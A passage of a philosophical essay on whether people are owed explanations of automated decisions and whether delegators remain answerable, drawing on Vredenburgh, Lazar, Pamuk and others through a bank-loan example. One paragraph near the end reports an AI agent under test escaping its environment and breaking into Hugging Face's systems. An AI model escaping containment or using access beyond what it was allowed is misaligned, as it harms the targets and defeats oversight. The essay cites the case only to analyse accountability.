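Explanations are more burdensome to produce than evidence of wrongdoing, so the right to explanation fails its second test if such evidence would serve people equally well. Vredenburgh considers the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified for all of them, but every employer rejected him. Each application included a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest score. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier, but had received no negative feedback on his behaviour at work since. His father, a retired lawyer, complained to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that the companies had discriminated against his son.

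Behm's case seems to count against the right to an explanation, because the word "red" was enough to start a complaint even though he never got an explanation. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants do not have a lawyer for a father and would not have known that the score pointed to possible discrimination. Similarly, someone who loses a job offer because of her credit score probably doesn't know that the employer treats it as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one. To see what is wrong with a criterion, people need to know why the employer thinks it relevant, and that is a normative explanation.

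The reply shows that somebody has to know the employer's reasons, but that person may not have to be the applicant. A regulator could demand the reasons, or look for discrimination in the results. Krishnan, a critic of explainability whom Buijsman discusses, argues that the distribution of outcomes is enough to identify bias. It might not be enough in a case like Behm's, because a regulator cannot compare rejection rates if employers do not record which applicants have bipolar disorder.

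Vredenburgh notes that protection against discrimination may be unusual in the labour market in requiring explanations, and that the case does not show that employers owe them for most hiring decisions. The case does support the narrower conclusion that people should have to explain why they use a criterion if it can wrong others in ways that the available statistics would not reveal.

### Simple explanations and accurate ones

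The third test, tolerable cost, leads to a dilemma. People can only use an explanation if it is true and they understand it. A simple explanation may omit what mattered, while an accurate one may be useless to anyone who cannot afford an expert to interpret it. The bank could tailor an explanation to each applicant, but it would have to collect more data, document every detail of its decisions and pay people to write the letters.

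Vredenburgh argues that decision-makers owe people only a high-level description of their rules, but that people should also have free experts to help them use it. To describe an opaque model, developers can build a simpler model with explicit rules and test whether it gives the same outputs on new cases. The experts would resemble caseworkers in the welfare system. When Indiana automated benefit eligibility decisions, people received notices citing a "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call to find out which document or signature was missing. An expert who sees many such notices can also detect patterns that no single applicant could.

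Her best example of a case where knowing the general rule was enough comes from Australia, where the government used an algorithm to detect overpaid benefits. The algorithm assumed that people earned their income evenly across the year. A fruit picker might earn 2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. The algorithm would treat her as earning 1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no income and was entitled to help. Once she knows the method, she can see the mistake and prove it with her payslips, without knowing how the algorithm processed her file.

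The Australian rule was simple, though, and it was the rule the algorithm used. Ana's bank may have only an approximation of its model. Suppose the model refuses 1,350 of 10,000 applications, and a simple rule agrees with it on 9,500 of the 10,000. If the rule would have accepted 400 of the refused applicants, almost 30% of those refused would get an explanation that does not account for their refusal. The bank should therefore test the rule specifically on refusals, and review the file again when the rule and the model disagree.

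Oh reads Vredenburgh as allowing some inaccuracy, provided that the standard rises with the stakes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the choice of standard also depends on the form of the explanation, the rules on disclosure and the purposes that disclosure serves. It discusses the notices that US lenders send when they refuse credit, using a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for selecting the reasons. If the purpose is to let people correct mistakes, a method that works for ordinary files but not for faulty ones is inadequate, because the people with faulty files most need the explanation.

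Vredenburgh may be too optimistic in thinking that algorithmic explanations are already possible and inexpensive. Inexpensive explanations exist, but the right to an explanation requires useful ones. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts who assessed explanations of a bank's automated decisions generally found them incomplete and hard to understand, and thought they did not let people exercise their rights effectively.

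### Duties of consideration

A bank could send Ana a clear letter without having given her application proper thought. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that automated systems sometimes lead them to violate these duties. The duties are both epistemic and practical. An epistemic duty might require the bank to base its view of Ana on relevant facts, and a practical duty might require it to give her interests some weight when it acts on that view. Grant and colleagues regard violations as a weighty reason against using opaque systems, though stronger reasons could outweigh it.

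This requirement differs from Vredenburgh's, and a bank could meet either without the other. If a loan officer spends an hour on Ana's file, weighs everything fairly, refuses her and says nothing, he has considered her properly but left her unable to plan or appeal. Suppose instead that a model refuses her on grounds that nobody at the bank knows, and a second program writes out a rule that roughly fits the decision. Ana may find the rule useful, but the bank still cannot tell whether the model took account of what mattered, and an explanation produced afterwards does not make up for it if the model did not.

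Duties of consideration also explain why someone might object to a sound refusal. Buijsman cites a related view among legal theorists that a fair procedure gives people a chance to be heard even when the right result can be reached without hearing them.

A bank with 10,000 applicants cannot spend an hour on each, and an officer with two minutes per file may give people no more consideration than a model would. But consideration need not always be individual. A teacher who sets a multiple-choice exam thinks hard about the questions and then marks every paper mechanically, and the pupils have no complaint as long as the questions were good and someone handles the exceptions. The bank could likewise do most of its thinking when it chooses its criteria. But if it uses an opaque model, it does not fully know what those criteria are. Buijsman's arrangement, in which people examine every application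 that the system has not approved, would still give individual consideration to the applicants with most reason to want it.

### Consent and trust

Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, start from an earlier moment, when Ana ticked a box to let the bank use her data. They analyse informed consent as permission based on an explanation of what the company will do. A doctor can give a reasonably complete explanation before routine surgery, but a company that uses machine learning often cannot, because it does not know in advance what its system will infer or how else it will use the data.

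Kim and Routledge conclude that consent in such cases has to include an assurance. A company that invites people to trust it with what it cannot yet describe commits itself to answering for the results, and its readiness to explain them afterwards is evidence of that commitment. By asking for this kind of consent, the company therefore takes on a duty to explain.

People harmed or wronged by the system may demand a remedial explanation. When Apple launched its credit card in 2019, David Hansson received a credit limit twenty times that of his wife, Jamie, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. Customer service blamed the algorithm. Without a better answer, Jamie could not tell what needed correcting or who should correct it. Kim and Routledge add that a genuine apology includes an account of what happened.

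People may request an updating explanation of how a company has used their data, even if nothing has gone wrong. Trust should change with the evidence, and without new evidence they can only go on trusting blindly. Kim and Routledge compare them to a patient who lets a surgeon remove some tissue. If the hospital later finds a research use for the tissue, she should have the chance to refuse.

This duty extends to people about whom nobody has decided anything. Someone who proves that she is human by clicking on pictures of traffic lights may be helping to train a recognition system, and on this view she can ask how her clicks were used. Neither self-advocacy nor consideration would give her that claim. But Kim and Routledge accept that the right loses much of its basis where consent is unnecessary or where there is good reason to do without it, and Vredenburgh's argument is strongest in those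 cases. A tax office does not ask for consent, and Ana's consent to a lender counts for less if every lender requires it.

They are more specific than Vredenburgh about how to explain a single decision. In the simplest kind of model, a person's score is a weighted sum,

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ,

where each x is a fact about the person and each β is the weight the model gives to it. A generic explanation lists the factors with the largest weights. A specific explanation lists those with the largest products βx for the person concerned.

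Suppose a bank's credit score adds 3 points for each year of credit history and subtracts 8 for each missed payment. Ana has 2 years of history and 2 missed payments, while the average applicant has 12 years and 1 missed payment. The generic explanation ranks missed payments first because 8 is more than 3. Multiplying these weights by Ana's own figures gives the same ranking, since her history adds 6 points and her missed payments subtract 16. But compared with the average applicant, she loses 3 × (12 − 2) = 30 points for her short history and only 8 for her extra missed payment. Ana most needs to hear about her short history, and the bank can identify it from the formula only by measuring each factor from a sensible starting point, such as the average. Kim and Routledge acknowledge that explaining a neural network is much harder, because the effect of one input depends on the others.

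### Superfluous, unobtainable or not the best means

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases there is no right to an explanation. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason (the idea that those who hold power must justify its use in terms citizens can accept), and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system. They argue that these rights are unnecessary, impossible to obtain or not the best way to secure what matters, and that people who defend them single out automated decisions without good reason.

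A right to an explanation may matter even when people can read their files, have errors corrected and appeal. Vredenburgh sees these protections as a package, because an appeal is of little use to people who do not know whether they should appeal. Buijsman adds that someone can accept all the facts behind a decision and still dispute the reasoning. Without an explanation, Ana could still find the merged record by reading her file, because she would notice two defaults that were not hers. But she would not notice that the model had counted her district against her, because the file gives her district correctly.

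The objection that explanations can't be obtained is convincing when someone demands to know exactly how a neural network reached one output. It is less convincing when they ask for the bank's rules and the reasons for them, because the bank decided what to predict, which data to use and how much risk to accept. If the bank cannot explain its refusals, that is partly because it chose this system, so it still has a duty to explain them, just as a builder who left no room for a required fire exit still has a duty to provide one.

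The remaining objection is that other means work better than explanations. Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to justify something as weighty as a right. When a practice harms a whole group, an audit will often be more effective than sending thousands of people an explanation. Audits are less suited to individual mistakes, because nobody knows in advance which decisions contain them.

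Suppose that 1% of the bank's 1,350 refusals, 13 or 14 of them, rest on mistakes that would be found only if the applicant saw an explanation. The bank does not know which refusals these are, so it would have to explain all of them. At five minutes each, that would take about 112 hours, or roughly one working day for each mistake found. That much work seems reasonable when people need the loan to earn a living, but perhaps not for a store card. The rarity of such mistakes therefore weakens the case for a right to an explanation of every decision more than the case for a right limited to serious decisions.

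### Judging outcomes instead

The philosopher Elanor Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, is sympathetic to the reasons for wanting explanations but doubts that automated systems can provide them. One way to explain an event is to identify something that made a difference to it, but which difference is worth knowing depends on the purpose. Suppose a lender says that an applicant's lack of a long loan history made the difference. That may satisfy an applicant who wants to do better next time, but one who wants to know whether the lender is fair will ask why a long history counts. It may be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it may just be more common among people who are well off.

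Taylor finds three problems with a right to such explanations. First, it is not clear that anyone can reliably identify what made the difference in a complex system. Second, when people want reasons, an automated system may have none to give, just as a cloud has no reason for raining on someone. Third, requiring institutions to provide these explanations would subject them to far more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced, which makes the right harder to defend.

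She recommends evaluating the outcomes of automated decisions instead, and compares this to Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what misogynists think. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to act, whatever went on inside it. In 2020, for instance, automated calculations replaced final exams for many British school students. Those from underperforming schools received lower grades, and that pattern alone was cause for complaint.

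But a pupil could not tell from that pattern whether her own grade was fair, and Ana could not use the bank's approval statistics to decide whether to pay off a debt or wait for another year's accounts. Taylor acknowledges that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would serve fairness and individual autonomy, and says that a developed proposal would have to show this.

Taylor's point about reasons weakens Vredenburgh's argument less than it first appears to. Vredenburgh asks what justifies the rule, not what motivates the system or even the staff, and a bank can answer that whether or not its software has reasons. Taylor allows that a system may reflect the reasons of the company that uses it, but observes that companies often keep these hidden. A right to explanation could end that secrecy.

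### When the criteria have to be discovered

In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz accept the interest in self-advocacy but argue that it cannot support a general right on its own. Explanations that serve this interest must be reliable, meaning that they track the truth, and verifiable, meaning that others can check them independently. Cordasco and Véliz argue that both properties conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where decision-makers cannot set the right criteria in advance and have to discover them.

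Imagine that Ana's bank also runs a fund for new businesses, which makes 20 awards from 100 applications. Nobody can list in advance what makes a new business survive. Over the years, an assessor has learned to notice things in interviews, such as how applicants respond when she points out a flaw in their plans. Of the 20 businesses she picks, 14 survive.

If she explains a rejection by citing only savings and signed orders, the applicant can check what she says, but she has omitted the actual reason, which is that the applicant reacted badly to criticism. If she gives that reason, she is telling the truth, but nobody can check it. She could make her explanations both reliable and verifiable by deciding on savings and orders alone, but suppose that only 11 of the 20 businesses she chose would then survive. That is three fewer than with her current method, and the people who would have run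 those three businesses are decision subjects too.

Cordasco and Véliz find a similar structure in AI systems. A model might pick up a useful pattern that nobody has a name for. The bank can then either forbid the model to use the pattern, which makes it less accurate, or describe the pattern by a familiar rule that is not quite true. When people are still owed a full explanation, they think the grounds are legality, fairness and trust.

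Many delegated decisions, however, are not open-ended. A benefits office applies criteria fixed by law, so it can give reliable and verifiable explanations without losing accuracy. Ana's loan falls in between, because the bank has to discover what predicts default but can decide for itself what share of her income repayments may take up.

Defenders of the right can also question whether accuracy should always take priority. Vredenburgh's test requires an arrangement to be justifiable to each person, so comparing 14 successful businesses with 11 does not settle the matter. It also matters that 80 rejected applicants would otherwise learn nothing they could check or use. Buijsman observes that studies find no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but this helps less here because those studies need an agreed measure of accuracy, which open-ended decisions often lack.

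For loans, Buijsman's arrangement would avoid much of the conflict, because only approvals would rest on patterns that nobody can state. The fund cannot use this arrangement, because it has only 20 awards and each one leaves fewer for everybody else. Vredenburgh's view leaves some room for such competitions, where it matters most that applicants are equally well placed to understand the criteria. A fairly abstract explanation may be enough for that.

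### Which decisions, which institutions, what content

These objections count against a right to a full explanation of every automated decision, but they don't defeat a narrower right. The case for it is strongest when a decision seriously harms someone or withholds something she is entitled to, as when an agency demands repayment of benefits. Vredenburgh thinks that in such cases the right rules out opaque procedures that give people no chance to understand how to comply with the rules. When people compete for important benefits, more abstract explanations can be enough, and an AI system could provide some of them. There is no right to an explanation of low-stakes decisions.

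Vredenburgh finds a similar difference in US law, which requires lenders to give reasons for every refusal of credit but generally requires employers to justify their hiring practices only once there is evidence of discrimination. Under one rule of thumb, regulators start to suspect a problem when one group's hiring rate is below 80% of another's. If an employer hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, the women's rate is about 67% of the men's. She explains the difference between lending and hiring by arguing that a single refusal of credit usually matters more than a single employer's rejection.

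Public bodies owe explanations, and so does any private institution that people cannot realistically avoid. Kim and Routledge's argument extends this duty to companies that people could have avoided but chose to trust with their data.

Ana needs to know the rule that led to her refusal, the reason for the rule, and the facts about her to which the bank applied it. A record of the model's calculations would be of little use to her. Vredenburgh mainly emphasizes general rules, but Ana needs the facts as well, because Buijsman is right that information about a system as a whole gives people little help in challenging a particular decision. She also needs someone who can explain the letter and someone with the power to change the outcome. If Grant and colleagues are right, the bank must also have considered what mattered before it refused her, and a letter cannot make up for a failure to do so.

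All this applies even if the refusal was sound. If Ana learns that the repayments would take too much of what she has left each month, she can look for a cheaper van, pay off a debt first or ask for a longer loan.

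## What those who hold power owe the public

Ana's claim to an explanation depends on what the refusal does to her, so her neighbours, who have never applied for a loan, have no such claim. But suppose a public agency lets an AI system decide who gets housing benefit, and nobody outside the agency can find out which rules the system applies or who approved it. The neighbours might object even if every decision is correct, because the agency acts in their name.

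The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) defends this objection in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*. He argues that those who govern with AI owe explanations mainly to the political community, and he sees this duty as a complement to Vredenburgh's individual right.

### From power to publicity

Lazar says that A has power over B if A can shape B's prospects, options or attitudes and B cannot do the same to A. AI can intensify such power and concentrate it in fewer hands. Some US courts use COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, to help decide whom to detain before trial. In the past, people could influence these decisions across many jurisdictions only through legislation or the courts. Now the head of the company that makes COMPAS can do so by telling engineers to prefer one definition of fairness to another.

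Lazar thinks power always needs justifying, even when it isn't bad, because it exposes people to wrongful interference, places some people above others and takes decisions away from the community. A good enough purpose can outweigh these objections without removing them. It therefore matters how people use power and whether they have the right to use it, as well as what they use it for.

Lazar uses "procedural legitimacy" to mean using power in the right way. It requires the powerful to stay within set limits, apply publicly known rules consistently, let people see and answer the evidence against them, and face challenge and removal if they fail. Authority is the right to exercise power, and the authority to govern comes from democratic authorisation.

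Both depend on publicity, meaning that reasonably competent members of the community can determine whether the powerful meet these standards. Citizens cannot remove an official for breaking a rule if they cannot tell whether she broke it. Lazar also compares authorisation with consent. If a woman goes abroad and lets a friend use her car, a neighbour who sees the friend driving off has reason to stop him unless he can show that she agreed, for instance by producing the keys. Citizens likewise cannot withdraw an authorisation unless they know what they have authorised and whether the authorisation is still in force.

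He makes a stronger claim about equality, that people do not have equal relations with others if they cannot tell whether those others are treating them as equals. This seems too strong for a single decision, since a clerk can treat a claimant fairly even if the claimant cannot see how the decision was made. The claim is more plausible for a lasting relationship in which one side can never check how the other is treating it.

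Lazar illustrates the link between authority and publicity with a town that appoints 100 special litter constables. A computer system picks them at random and notifies them in secret, and nobody keeps a record. One constable then orders a passer-by to pick up litter he didn't drop. If she had real authority, her order would give him some reason to obey and give bystanders a reason not to interfere. But she can't show that she has it, and Lazar concludes that the town failed to give the constables authority.

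A police officer who has left her badge at home still has authority, and her station can confirm who she is. Nobody can confirm the constable's appointment, so the comparison doesn't show that the constable has authority too. The constable example makes a good case for public records of who holds authority, but a weaker one for requiring the town to explain its software. If the town had published the 100 names, passers-by could have checked them without knowing how the program worked. They would need to know more only if they suspected that it had picked the mayor's friends.

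### What the duty demands

AI makes publicity harder because companies keep systems secret, the systems have too many parts for any one person to understand, and machine-learned models rely on patterns that even experts struggle to interpret. Lazar argues that what governments must explain depends on what the community needs to know to judge legitimacy and authority. He doesn't conclude that they must explain the inner workings of their models.

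Suppose the benefits agency uses an unauthorised system to refuse a claimant who is not entitled to anything. Lazar thinks the claimant may have no valid complaint, because the refusal was justified. But the rest of the community has a valid complaint, because it has a right to decide who exercises power over its members and how.

The agency therefore does not have to send every claimant an explanation, as long as it can provide one when the community asks. It can often explain the system as a whole. If it decides 10,000 claims a year, it could publish one account of the rules, the data, the tests and the people responsible. Lazar thinks the right level of explanation depends on the stakes and on what is feasible. A social media platform's decision to demote one post may matter little, but its general policy on demoting posts can shape public debate.

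The account must cover more than the written rules. Citizens need to know what data the system uses, and whether changing only a claimant's race would change the result. This test has limits, because a model can infer race from other features. Citizens also need to know how easily the results could have been different. Suppose two equally accurate models each refuse 1,350 of the 10,000 claims, but only 1,000 claims are refused by both. Another 700 are refused by only one model, so their results depend on which model the agency picked, and somebody should be able to explain that choice.

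Lazar also requires an audit trail, a record that traces a decision to the person who made it, then to whoever authorised that person, and so on back to the public. A legislature might authorise a minister, who authorises an agency, which hires a supplier. If the supplier's engineers decide that a 60% chance of fraud is enough to stop a payment, the decision can't be traced back to the public, because nobody with authority chose that figure.

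Lazar's own example is online copyright. Governments generally protect platforms from liability for pirated material if they promptly remove it, so platforms have an incentive to remove too much. In effect they rewrite copyright law, which nobody authorised them to do. (The Australian benefits algorithm that averaged people's incomes also applied a rule it had no business applying.)

Lazar thinks a community should also know the reasons of officials who act in its name. He imagines someone who follows a horoscope in every decision and happens to do well. This person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right, and Lazar thinks the same is true of a community that relies on models it cannot understand. The comparison is a little unfair to tested systems. A community that knows what its system is for and how well it performs is more like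 a patient who takes a drug because trials support it.

### Public reason

Reuben Binns and Jocelyn Maclure base similar duties on public reason, which requires grounds that people with different values can accept. Binns starts with a dispute in which a bank defends refusing an applicant by citing its model's past success, and the applicant replies that she does not trust machine learning. If the bank's standards prevail, accountability becomes a formality, but if hers do, any applicant could reject even a careful and fair decision.

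Binns argues that a bank must defend its system's factual assumptions and values on grounds that all reasonable people could accept. The same standard limits what the people subject to its decisions can demand. For example, a tenant whom landlords used to favour because of his religion has no legitimate complaint when a new system stops favouring him for it.

Maclure argues that the law should require organisations that automate decisions to show that they can explain and justify those that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. Lazar answers the objection that human decision-makers are opaque too by arguing that human institutions can report the procedures they followed and the evidence they used without examining anyone's private motives. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* also argues that human and AI decisions are not equally opaque, because people who give reasons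 often then hold themselves to them.

Public reason may require less than Maclure thinks, though. A regulator could approve an opaque diagnostic system because trials show that it is safe and accurate, and people with very different values can accept that reason. But trials could not settle how many honest claimants a benefits system may wrongly cut off to catch one cheat.

A system could also pass Binns's test and fail Lazar's, or the reverse. A rule that everyone would find reasonable passes Binns's test but fails Lazar's if the official who adopted it had no authority to do so. If a legislature openly tells the agency to favour married couples because marriage is sacred, citizens can see who decided and why, but many could reasonably reject that reason. Lazar thinks it probably matters more that such reasons are on the public record, where people can object to them, than that nobody could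 reasonably reject them.

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency* (2025), criticises both accounts. She argues that Binns gives citizens too small a role, because they receive justifications that meet a fixed standard when they should be arguing about the standard. She classes Lazar's account as what Waldron calls forensic accountability, because Lazar assesses AI systems against established procedural rules.

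Her main evidence against Lazar is the 2020 British grading algorithm, which Elanor Taylor also discusses. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools had their grades reduced the most. The education secretary had authorised the algorithm, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate by age, race, sex or religion. The public still condemned it as unfair, and the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned.

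The case suggests that Lazar's list of things to explain is too short, because a community also needs to know who gains and who loses from a system. It does not refute him, since he treats whether power serves a good purpose as separate from procedure and authority, and publicity also helped the protesters see what the algorithm had done and who was responsible. Pamuk's "forensic" label fits Lazar's account of procedure better than his account of authority. His demand that officials give reasons because they act for the public is close to Waldron's agent accountability.

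### Whether good outcomes are enough

According to Lazar, the philosopher Richard Arneson holds that the right to exercise power depends only on using it well. Suppose an opaque system that no legislature authorised wrongly refuses 200 of 10,000 benefit claims, while an authorised system that officials can explain wrongly refuses 500. An instrumentalist, who judges power by its results, would choose the opaque system, because 300 more people would get money they are entitled to.

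Lazar replies that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator, just because he is a dictator. Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari (2022) likewise argue in *Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy* that accuracy and efficiency are not enough to make public authority legitimate. But an instrumentalist could say that the only reason to overthrow the dictator is that he, or his successor, may turn cruel. Enoch remarks in *On Estlund's democratic authority* that nothing about the relation between democracy and legitimacy or authority is obvious.

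Lazar has another reply that is harder for an instrumentalist to dismiss. He thinks London's point about unexplained medical treatments depends on trials that show the treatments work, and on patients having good reason to trust doctors, whose interests align with theirs. These conditions often fail when institutions govern with AI. If a judge detains a defendant because a system predicts that he would be rearrested, nobody can find out whether the prediction was right. The benefits agency may say that its system wrongly refuses only 200 people, but citizens have no reason to rely on that figure unless someone independent can check it. Instrumentalists therefore have reason to want publicity too, though only as a safeguard.

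Governments can also usually avoid choosing between good results and legitimacy. A legislature could openly authorise the more accurate system, itself set the threshold for refusal and require independent tests. Since Lazar does not demand technical explanations of the model, this would largely meet his standards. If the legislature could not act in time, 300 people's rent would be a strong reason to use the opaque system temporarily. Lazar allows exceptions for extremely valuable goals, but the community would still have a complaint about how the agency came to use the system.

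### Whether the argument reaches private firms

Lazar argues that all power needs justification, but that the standards are most demanding when the stakes are high and the powerful govern. Governing means settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. Large platforms govern when they police copyright for states or decide what people may say online where no law applies.

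Lazar doubts that platforms can adequately defend themselves by saying that their users agreed to the terms, because the data users share can reveal things about people who never agreed, and because leaving the digital world altogether is too burdensome to be a reasonable alternative.

Ana's bank is a harder case. It has power over her, and she has a lot at stake, but it is mostly deciding how to risk its own money. That hardly amounts to governing as long as other lenders use different criteria. But if every lender in the country used the same supplier's model, the supplier would come close to deciding who can borrow, without anyone having authorised it to do so.

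A bank also governs when the state makes it enforce the law. If a law punishes banks for every money launderer they miss, but not for closing an innocent customer's account, banks will close too many accounts, just as platforms remove too much material. The public can reasonably ask who decided that banks should do this.

Even an ordinary lender may owe the public something. Lazar says in a footnote that the powerful need at least a licence from the broader political community, and banks literally hold licences. The regulator that grants them could therefore demand to know, on the public's behalf, whether the bank's system stays within the rules. This would not give Ana's neighbours a right to question the bank themselves, or tell Ana why the bank refused her.

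Relying on a regulator to oversee platforms carries a further risk, because a government that supervises what people see online gains power over public debate. Aytac proposes boards of randomly selected citizens to govern the algorithms of the largest platforms, partly to avoid giving governments too much power. These boards would have a better claim to authority than the companies do, but their members would still need experts to explain what the algorithms do.

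### Explaining models or policies

In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups, and would revoke the visas of the students it identified. According to Pamuk, news reports counted 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. The government did not show the students the evidence against them or explain how it used AI in these decisions.

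Pamuk thinks an explanation of the model would have helped the public very little. If officials had told a student which phrases led to the decision, other students could have avoided those phrases, but they would have been less free to speak. A list of the phrases the model weighted most would not have shown whether the policy was justified. To judge that, the public would have needed to know how officials defined support for terrorism, whose posts they used to train the model, which nationalities it affected most, and how they weighed a mistaken revocation against a missed sympathiser.

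Explanations can increase the power they are supposed to check. Pamuk imagines a child protection system that tells parents what they must change to keep their child. They might have to move house or start mental health treatment, and they would have little choice but to comply, even if the advice made no sense to them.

She therefore proposes "system-level justifications", in which officials defend what they designed a system to achieve, how they trained it, and how it distributes benefits and burdens. Muralidharan and Savulescu similarly argue that people can better challenge an individual decision if the algorithm is justifiable than if it is merely transparent.

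But a justification of the policy may not describe what the model does. The benefits agency might say that it stops payments that are likely to be fraudulent, while its model relies heavily on the claimant's district. Testing the model on altered files could reveal this without tracing its calculations. Publicity therefore requires evidence of how the model behaves as well as a defence of the policy.

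### Whether experts can stand in for citizens

Few citizens will read such test results, and sometimes they should not see all of them. Businesses could manipulate a search engine if they knew exactly how it ranked pages, and an army cannot explain its AI-assisted decisions to its enemies. Lazar thinks institutions can meet the duty in these cases by explaining themselves to the public's representatives, in a secure setting if necessary. De Laat (2018), in *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data*, concludes that full transparency is feasible only for oversight bodies and normally inadvisable for the public.

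Pamuk warns that governments' reliance on experts gives those experts power of their own. Officials often do not understand the AI systems they use, so they hire experts, frequently from the company that designed the system. These experts have to decide what counts as bias or fairness, and neither officials nor the public can easily tell whether the experts are serving the public interest or their own.

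Pamuk's example is a tool that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses to score the risk that a child will suffer maltreatment. The county has been unusually open, publishing much of its data and information about its methods and seeking outside evaluations and an ethics study. The tool's designers reported that it reduced racial bias, and an evaluation the county commissioned found no significant racial bias. But other researchers found racial disparities in the tool's predictions, and found that staff had reduced these disparities because they mistrusted its advice. Another critic argued that the tool discriminates against the poor. Pamuk complains that county officials have never publicly defended their goals and trade-offs to the families most affected.

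Outside researchers can do part of this work. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* questions whether an explanation must come from the decision-maker, since people can sometimes find one by examining the circumstances of the decision. Most citizens could not check the researchers' calculations, but they could find out who paid for an evaluation, whether the evaluators had access to the records, and whether the county acted on the findings. Similarly, passers-by could check a published list of litter constables without understanding the program that picked them.

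But researchers cannot take over the county's duty to defend its choices. Suppose investigating 1,000 families a year rather than 600 would identify 20 more families in which a child is in danger, and would also mean investigating 380 others needlessly. Researchers can estimate these numbers and check one another's estimates, but they have no special authority to say whether the extra investigations are worth it. An official who answers to voters should make that choice and defend it publicly, including to the 380 families.

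## Why the delegator remains answerable

An official who decides to investigate 1,000 families a year can defend that number because she chose it. It is harder for her to answer a family that asks why the county's system picked them. She did not pick them, could not have predicted that the system would, and may never find out why it did. People normally answer for what they control and understand, so some philosophers have concluded that nobody is responsible in such cases.

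### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias 2004) starts from the usual way of assigning responsibility for machines. An operator who uses a machine as the manual describes answers for the results, because she can learn from the manual what to expect. If the machine does not work as described, the manufacturer answers. This does not work for a machine that keeps learning in use, because neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Nobody had enough control over the lift to deserve the blame. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

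Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, thinks the machine itself cannot be held responsible. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers no longer control what it does, just as parents no longer control children who have left home. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose the target. Sparrow thinks trying the aircraft for a war crime would make no sense, because only something that can suffer can be punished. He compares the aircraft to a child soldier, who acts too independently for a commander to control but understands too little to be responsible for killing.

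The argument depends on three claims: responsibility requires control and knowledge, people who use learning systems lack both, and the systems themselves cannot be responsible. If the argument is sound, Ana's bank can tell her that nobody there is responsible for the decision to refuse her loan.

### How much control people lose

The bank did not foresee that its system would refuse Ana, but it could have learned from its tests to expect about 950 refusals of people who would have repaid. It also chose to refuse everyone the system flagged. Matthias describes a case with the same structure, in which a system checks biopsies for lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. Its programmer has made missed cancers very unlikely in exchange for more false alarms. Matthias thinks nobody can fairly hold the programmer responsible for a false alarm, since he did the best he could. But somebody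 decided how many false alarms to accept for each cancer found, and that person can explain the choice.

Sparrow's argument applies only to systems that pursue their own goals. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of his day were like long-range artillery, whose users answer for shells that land off target. A model that scores loan applications is much closer to artillery than to the aircraft in his example.

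It is harder to see why delegators remain answerable when an AI agent plans its own steps. In July 2026, an agent that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* reports that the agent took roughly 17,600 actions over several days and that no human directed each one. But people had told it to pursue advanced exploitation, made it less likely to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. They can still answer for those choices even though they lost control of the individual steps.

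Gaps of this kind are older than machine learning. Matthias describes a remotely controlled vehicle that falls into a hole on Mars because of a sandstorm and the 20 minutes a radio signal takes to arrive. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. Committees can produce gaps too. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) says a gap exists when nobody is counterfactually responsible, which means roughly that no single person could have prevented the outcome. Suppose three managers decide by majority vote whether to buy the lending system, and all three vote yes. None of them could have changed the result by voting no, so on this definition none of them is responsible for the purchase. It would still be odd if none of them had to explain their vote.

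### Answering without being to blame

The managers' case suggests that someone may owe an explanation even if the usual conditions for responsibility are missing. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, develops this idea using Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be unfair to blame the driver, but he can't tell the parents that the accident has nothing to do with him. They may ask him what happened and what precautions he took. Kiener proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. He calls this strict moral answerability because it does not require fault. Unlike strict liability in law, under which evidence of care makes no difference, it lets the driver escape blame by showing that he was careful.

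Kiener's argument builds on John Gardner's view that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to do what it requires. If a father has reason to take his children to the beach today and fails to, he has reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, when the driver's precautions fail, his reason to protect pedestrians becomes a reason to do the next best thing, which includes answering to the family. Kiener admits that this argument is not conclusive, but offers it as the best explanation of what the driver owes.

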